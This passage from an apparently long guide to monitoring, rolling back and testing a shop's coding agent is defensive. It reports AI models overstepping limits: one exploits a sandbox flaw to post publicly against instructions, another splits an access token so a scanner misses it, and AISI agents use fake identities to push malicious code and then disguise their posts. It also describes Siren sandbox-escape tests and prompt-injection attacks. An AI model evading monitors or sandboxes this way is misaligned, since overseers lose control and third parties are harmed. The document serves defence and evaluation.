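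Killing an agent may also leave outside resources running. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source, containerized systems built with LangGraph, an agent framework. Of the 22 that created outside sandboxes or other paid resources, 14 had no way to release them after a sudden kill. An owner needs a list of such resources that remains available after the agent's process dies.

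The response may also include telling outsiders. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical-services portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August, 54 days later, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. If the shop deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not reconstruct an incident it discovered this late.

### How Planarian restores an earlier state

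Undoing an agent's changes is easier if the owner has saved the state of its environment during the run. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the state of local files, running programs and some outside services together. Restoring only the files could leave a report on disk that contradicts a database the agent changed at the same time.

Planarian can take a snapshot of the current state, roll back to a saved snapshot, or fork a separate copy from one. To take a snapshot, it waits for current tool calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, saves the sandbox's files and memory, and records the current position in the log of calls to outside services. Where possible, it stores only what has changed since the last snapshot.

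An outside database may not be able to return to an earlier state, so Planarian records how to reverse each change. Suppose a second agent manages the shop's prices and wrongly changes the price of a mug from 12 to 1.20.

| Step | What Planarian does |
|---|---|
| Before the change | Saves the old row, with its price of 12 |
| Change | Sets the price to 1.20 |
| After the change | Saves the identifier of the changed row |
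| Rollback | Writes the old price back |

The first three steps form one database transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent made several changes, Planarian reverses the latest first. It blocks any call that it cannot work out how to reverse.

Guo and colleagues found that Planarian slowed nine system administration tasks by about 1 per cent, 16 software-building tasks by under 3 per cent and 50 database tasks by 3 per cent. Saving complete snapshots instead slowed the system administration tasks by 20 per cent and the software-building tasks by 59 per cent. They replayed recorded runs with the original waiting times for the model, and Planarian did much of its work during those waits. A faster model would leave Planarian less time to work without delaying the task.

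The prototype can reverse only SQL database operations, so it could not undo a comment on the issue tracker. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. If a shop employee corrected the mug's price to 13 before the rollback, Planarian could overwrite that correction with 12.

When Planarian restores the files, it keeps the agent's context so that the agent remembers which attempts failed. This helps after an ordinary mistake, but after an attack any planted instructions also remain in the context and could cause the same harm again. After a suspected prompt injection, the owner should restart the agent with a new context and a snapshot taken before it read the hostile text.

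### Messages, payments and resumed runs

Some effects remain even if the software restores every file and database row.

| Effect | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file in the sandbox | Restore a snapshot | Nothing, if no other machine used it |
| Wrong price in the database | Restore the old price | Orders that customers placed at the wrong price |
| Public comment | Delete it | Copies and email notifications |
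| Refund to an attacker | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the attacker refuses |
| Disclosed server list | Change the servers' names and addresses | Knowledge of how the company's network works |

The owner can let the agent edit files freely and check the results afterwards, but needs to check messages and payments before they are sent. A short delay can make some of them reversible. If the harness holds every refund for an hour, the owner can cancel one during that time without the recipient's cooperation.

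Resuming an interrupted run can repeat these effects. Suppose the harness posts a comment and then crashes before recording the action. When it restarts from the last saved state, it posts the comment again. With a payment, the same crash could charge a customer twice.

Mastouri and colleagues interrupted runs on two systems that used LangGraph's production server. Both systems later resumed and completed their runs, but repeated the interrupted step, including its model call. On another system, the user had to submit the request again, which repeated every earlier model call. The researchers did not observe repeated payments, but a payment or other outside action in a repeated step could happen twice in the same way.

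The usual remedy is to give each outside action a unique number before attempting it. The payment service stores the number and rejects a second charge that uses it. If the issue tracker does not support this, the harness can search the issue for its own earlier comment before posting.

Saved state can also be less durable than an owner expects. Mastouri and colleagues found that a restart would lose the paused run in 23 of the 56 systems that paused for a person's input and whose code made the outcome clear. At the shop, a restart could therefore lose a repair while the developer was still reading the approval request. The harness should store the paused run outside the process and check that the approval has not expired when the run resumes.

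### How OpenAI paused and restored an internal deployment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a recovery that involved changing the agent's safeguards as well as undoing its actions. The company had given some employees access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around the restriction.

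In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in their own record attempts.

In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while its program was running, so the scanner never found the complete token. OpenAI points out that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

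OpenAI paused access to the model. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also made the model's actions easier for users to see, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

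Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process on the machine that the model had permission to kill. It did no damage only because it timed out, so its low rating was partly due to luck.

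OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It published no detection or false-alarm rates, and the replay used failures OpenAI already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. The monitoring covered only this deployment, not the separate evaluation in which agents attacked Hugging Face that month.

The company took a similar approach after the September incident. According to Mediafax, it decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run with further safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes offline environments for this work and the return to frontier training with stronger defences.

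The shop can restore its agent in stages too. After a serious alert, the owner should keep the agent off until somebody has explained what happened and changed the rule or permission that allowed it. The agent could then work on bug reports from the shop's own developers, with a person reading every comment, before the owner lets it read strangers' reports again.

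## Testing the monitoring before relying on it

The shop now has a sandbox, rules, detectors and a procedure for alerts, but nobody has checked that they work. A typing error in a file path can disable a rule, and a sensor that never started produces the same empty log as a quiet week. The owner should test the system in this order before the agent reads its first report from a stranger:

1. Try a forbidden action and confirm that the system refuses it and logs the refusal.
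2. Try every known way for an action to take effect.
3. Replay harmless work and count how often the monitoring interferes.
4. Attack the agent.
5. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the tools or the harness.

The order matters because the later results mean little if the monitor was not running or did not cover the action.

### Trying the forbidden actions

The owner already tries to reach an unlisted site from inside the sandbox before every run. This can serve as the first test if the owner also checks that the attempt appears in the log store on the other machine.

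A control can log a refusal and still let the action through, so a log entry is not enough to show that the action was blocked. Toyoda and colleagues start every guardscope run with a forbidden action, and they accept a refusal as real only if a separate kernel sensor confirms that the action had no effect. They also discard the first run of each setup, because programs write extra files when they first start.

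For the second step, the owner can write a small program that tries one harmless action for each route out of the sandbox or around the rules. The owner should use an invented server list and a private copy of the issue tracker, so that a failed test discloses nothing.

| Route | Harmless test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Contact an unlisted site, ignoring the proxy settings | Fails, and the sensor records the attempt |
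| Name lookup | Look up an invented site name | Fails, and the sensor records the attempt |
| Package registry | Try to publish an empty package | The proxy refuses and logs the request |
| Protected file | Add a blank line to CLAUDE.md, directly and through a symbolic link | Fails, and the file's fingerprint stays the same |
| Background program | Start a program that outlives its command and then opens a file | The sensor links the file to the tool call |
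| Scheduled job | Schedule a program to open a file a minute later | The sensor links the file to the tool call |
| Comment | Open the server list, then propose a comment in free text | The harness posts a fixed sentence instead |
| Code changes | Edit the code after the tests pass, then try to export it | The harness refuses |

The scheduled job would probably expose a gap in the monitoring. The harness puts all the programs a command starts into one control group, but the scheduler starts the job later, outside that group. The sensor would record the opened file without the number of the tool call. The owner could leave the scheduler out of the microVM, because the shop's agent does not need it.

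A ready-made benchmark can test part of the isolation. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 18 scenarios, an agent in a container tries to read a protected file on the host. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

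In the published tests, leading models escaped through common configuration mistakes, such as a container with administrator rights over its host, but failed at the kernel exploits. The kernel result is already out of date, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a container through a known kernel flaw in July. The public scenarios also use only known kinds of weakness and test only containers, so passing them would be little evidence that the shop's microVM can contain an agent.

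No list of routes is complete, so the traces of ordinary runs are worth searching for access that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that such a search of the company's recent internal evaluations of unreleased models found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

### Replaying harmless repairs

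To measure false positives, the owner needs recordings of harmless work. The agent could spend a few weeks on bug reports from the shop's own developers, and software could then replay the recorded actions under the new rules. The owner should set some recordings aside while adjusting the rules, then test the rules on those. Otherwise, the test would measure how well the rules fit the recordings used to adjust them.

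If the owner replays 100 such recordings and the rules block three, the best estimate of the false-positive rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. At 40 repairs a week, that could mean anywhere from about one blocked repair a month to more than three a week.

Replaying a recording also cannot show how an agent would respond to being blocked. Suppose the rules block a package that the agent downloaded during the status-page repair. The replay continues with the recorded next step, a script that needs the missing package, and fails. A live agent might have chosen an approved package, written its own parser or looked for a way around the proxy. The replay therefore shows that the rule interfered, but not whether the repair would have failed.

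Tests that replay recorded attacks can overstate how many attacks the monitoring would stop. If a rule blocks the third step of a recording, the test counts the attack as stopped, although a live agent might have reached the same goal another way. The owner should therefore repeat some of the blocked runs with the model choosing its own steps.

### Running attacks

The simplest attack test is a script that makes the harness carry out a harmful sequence, such as opening the invented server list and proposing a comment that contains it. This tests the monitor even if the model would never take those steps itself. Planting instructions in a test report is closer to a real attack, but that attack can fail either because the model ignores the instructions or because the monitor stops it.

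The owner can separate the monitor's effect from the model's own resistance by also running the planted attacks with the monitor switched off. Some models resist standard attacks by themselves. When Ma and colleagues tried a standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, it succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks also overstate protection against an adversary who adapts, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both report.

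An owner can use a language model to play such an adversary. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary software, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The shop's search of each comment for server names works on the same principle.

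An automated attacker may also fail because it is a poor attacker. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a method of training agents to resist prompt injection, tested its defence with a program that learns from its successful attacks. The program received no useful signal, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence that the defence is robust. The shop's owner should first try the attacker on the agent without the monitor. If it makes no progress there, its failure against the monitored agent is little evidence that the monitor works.

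### How much a clean result proves

Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its tests, but a monitor that sometimes misses attacks could have done the same by luck. If a monitor misses a share p of attacks, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A monitor that missed about 0.9 per cent of attacks would still have a one in 20 chance of passing all 344 tests.

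| Independent tests without a miss | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 344 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

One miss in 344 tests would raise the limit to about 1.4 per cent. Even at a miss rate of 0.9 per cent, an attacker who made 80 independent attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which attack tests rarely are. If the 344 attacks were slight variations on 40 ideas, and the monitor always treated variations of the same idea the same way, the owner would effectively have 40 tests, and the limit would be about 7 per cent. The 15,000 attacks on the output filter have the same problem, because the attacker developed new attempts from earlier ones.

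The limit also applies only to attacks like those tested. Blocking a thousand attempts to post the server list does not show how often the monitor would miss a malicious patch.

A small shop cannot easily invent 1,000 different attacks, so it cannot show by testing that a language-model judge almost never fails. It can learn more from a few tests of a fixed barrier. If the microVM has no network route except the one to the proxy, a direct connection fails every time, whatever text an attacker plants. This is a good reason to use fixed barriers wherever the work allows, and to save long series of attack tests for judgements that depend on wording.

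### AISI's July 2026 exercise

Attack tests can cause harm if the agent has access to real systems. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
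|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

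None of the agents escaped from the sandbox or tried to. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended limits, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

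These conditions make the exercise a poor guide to how often a coding agent would behave this way in a shop. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A confidence interval calculated from ten runs out of 122 would therefore be misleading.

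The exercise is more useful as a test of monitoring. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. It is now adding some, tightening network controls, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

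For the shop, this means testing whether the system raises an alert and how long the alert takes to reach a person. The owner could have a test program open the fake key on a Saturday night, then record when somebody notices and when the microVM freezes.

### How Siren tempts agents to leave

AISI's agents caused trouble without leaving their sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when they could leave. The models get routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside, such as a password or a file that would help with the task. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), an agent that escapes enters a second sandbox with no connection to the real world, so the test cannot cause an incident like AISI's.

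Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or at least tried or looked, in a fifth to a third of the scenarios. Anthropic then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. One rule was to stop and report when the task needed something the agent had not received. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the six models tested then reached outside 68 to 96 per cent less often. The rate fell to about 2 per cent or less for the newest models, but Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of the scenarios.

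Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that removing deadlines and cost warnings from the instructions changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. When Anthropic removed text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points for five of the six models. Giving the agent a tool for reporting a weakness in the sandbox reduced the rate by 7 to 33 points.

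Anthropic deliberately weakened every barrier in Siren, so the test cannot show that clear rules protect better than any barrier, which Faisal says is the lesson Anthropic drew from it. Rules in an agent's instructions also work only if the model follows them, and a model deceived by planted text may not. The shop's owner should add such rules because they take almost no effort, but should still rely on the sandbox for protection.

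The rates do not measure how often agents leave sandboxes in ordinary use. Anthropic chose tempting scenarios, some of which could not be completed inside the sandbox, and ran them without the safeguards used in its released products. In 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, the newest models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Clubic notes that the researchers do not know whether the models' restraint came from that suspicion or from their training. If it came from suspicion, the same models might behave worse in real work.

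### When to repeat the tests

Siren also shows why an old test result may not apply to a new model. Mythos 5 misused what it found outside the sandbox in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and the newest models in at most 1.6 per cent. The newer models did better, but an update could also make an agent more persistent or better at finding holes. AISI admits it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

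After a change, the owner only has to repeat the tests that the change could affect. A new tool, harness version or kernel version can open a new route, so the owner should try all the routes again. A new model can respond differently to refusals and planted text, so the owner should run live repairs and attacks instead of replays. After changing a rule, the owner should replay the harmless recordings as well as the attacks, because a rule that blocks more attacks often blocks more useful work.

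This only works if the owner knows what has changed. Toyoda and colleagues record the exact version of the harness, the control and the test actions for every run, so that others can repeat the measurement. The shop should store the same details with its test results, along with the model's version and the agent's instructions.

### Yardsticks for an assessor

A customer or an auditor may want to compare the shop's system with a published standard. Coder's chief executive surveys the candidates in an article for TechRadar. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a top-ten list for agentic applications and a cheat sheet on securing agents. Both describe common threats and remedies, so an assessor can use them to find a risk the owner forgot. They do not measure whether a remedy works in a particular deployment or provide a score for comparing two sandboxes.

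NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organisation governs its risks. An assessor could use it to ask who at the shop accepted the risk of letting the agent read strangers' reports. The framework does not assess the technical boundary around an agent, so a company could follow it carefully and still have a sandbox that leaks.

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, comes closest to a technical score. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running code, limits on resources, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. It scores each layer from 0 to 3 for how finely the owner can set it and from 0 to 4 for strength.

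| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | An agent with unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The program can ignore the limit | Proxy settings that a program may bypass |
| 2 | The program cannot bypass the limit, but an operator can change it | A proxy that is the only way out |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit and nobody can lift it once it applies | A filter on a program's system calls |
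| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox | A key that only an outside proxy holds |

The project has scored 26 products, but it inferred nearly all the scores from documentation. It also supplies a program that tests documented claims in a running sandbox, which provides better evidence. No single product does well at every layer, so the project advises combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. However, those scores do not show whether one product creates a way to bypass another.

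TechRadar identifies two further gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the agent or replacing its credentials. It also scores whether logs exist and resist tampering, but not how quickly an alert reaches a person. A system like AISI's could therefore score well for logging even if nobody noticed an agent's behaviour for days.

A sandbox can also score well and still allow the attack that matters most to the shop. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed if the layers for files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The shop's first sandbox would probably have met this condition, because the host enforced the limits on files, the proxy was the only way out, and the issue tracker's key never entered the sandbox. However, it would not have stopped the attack through the bug report.
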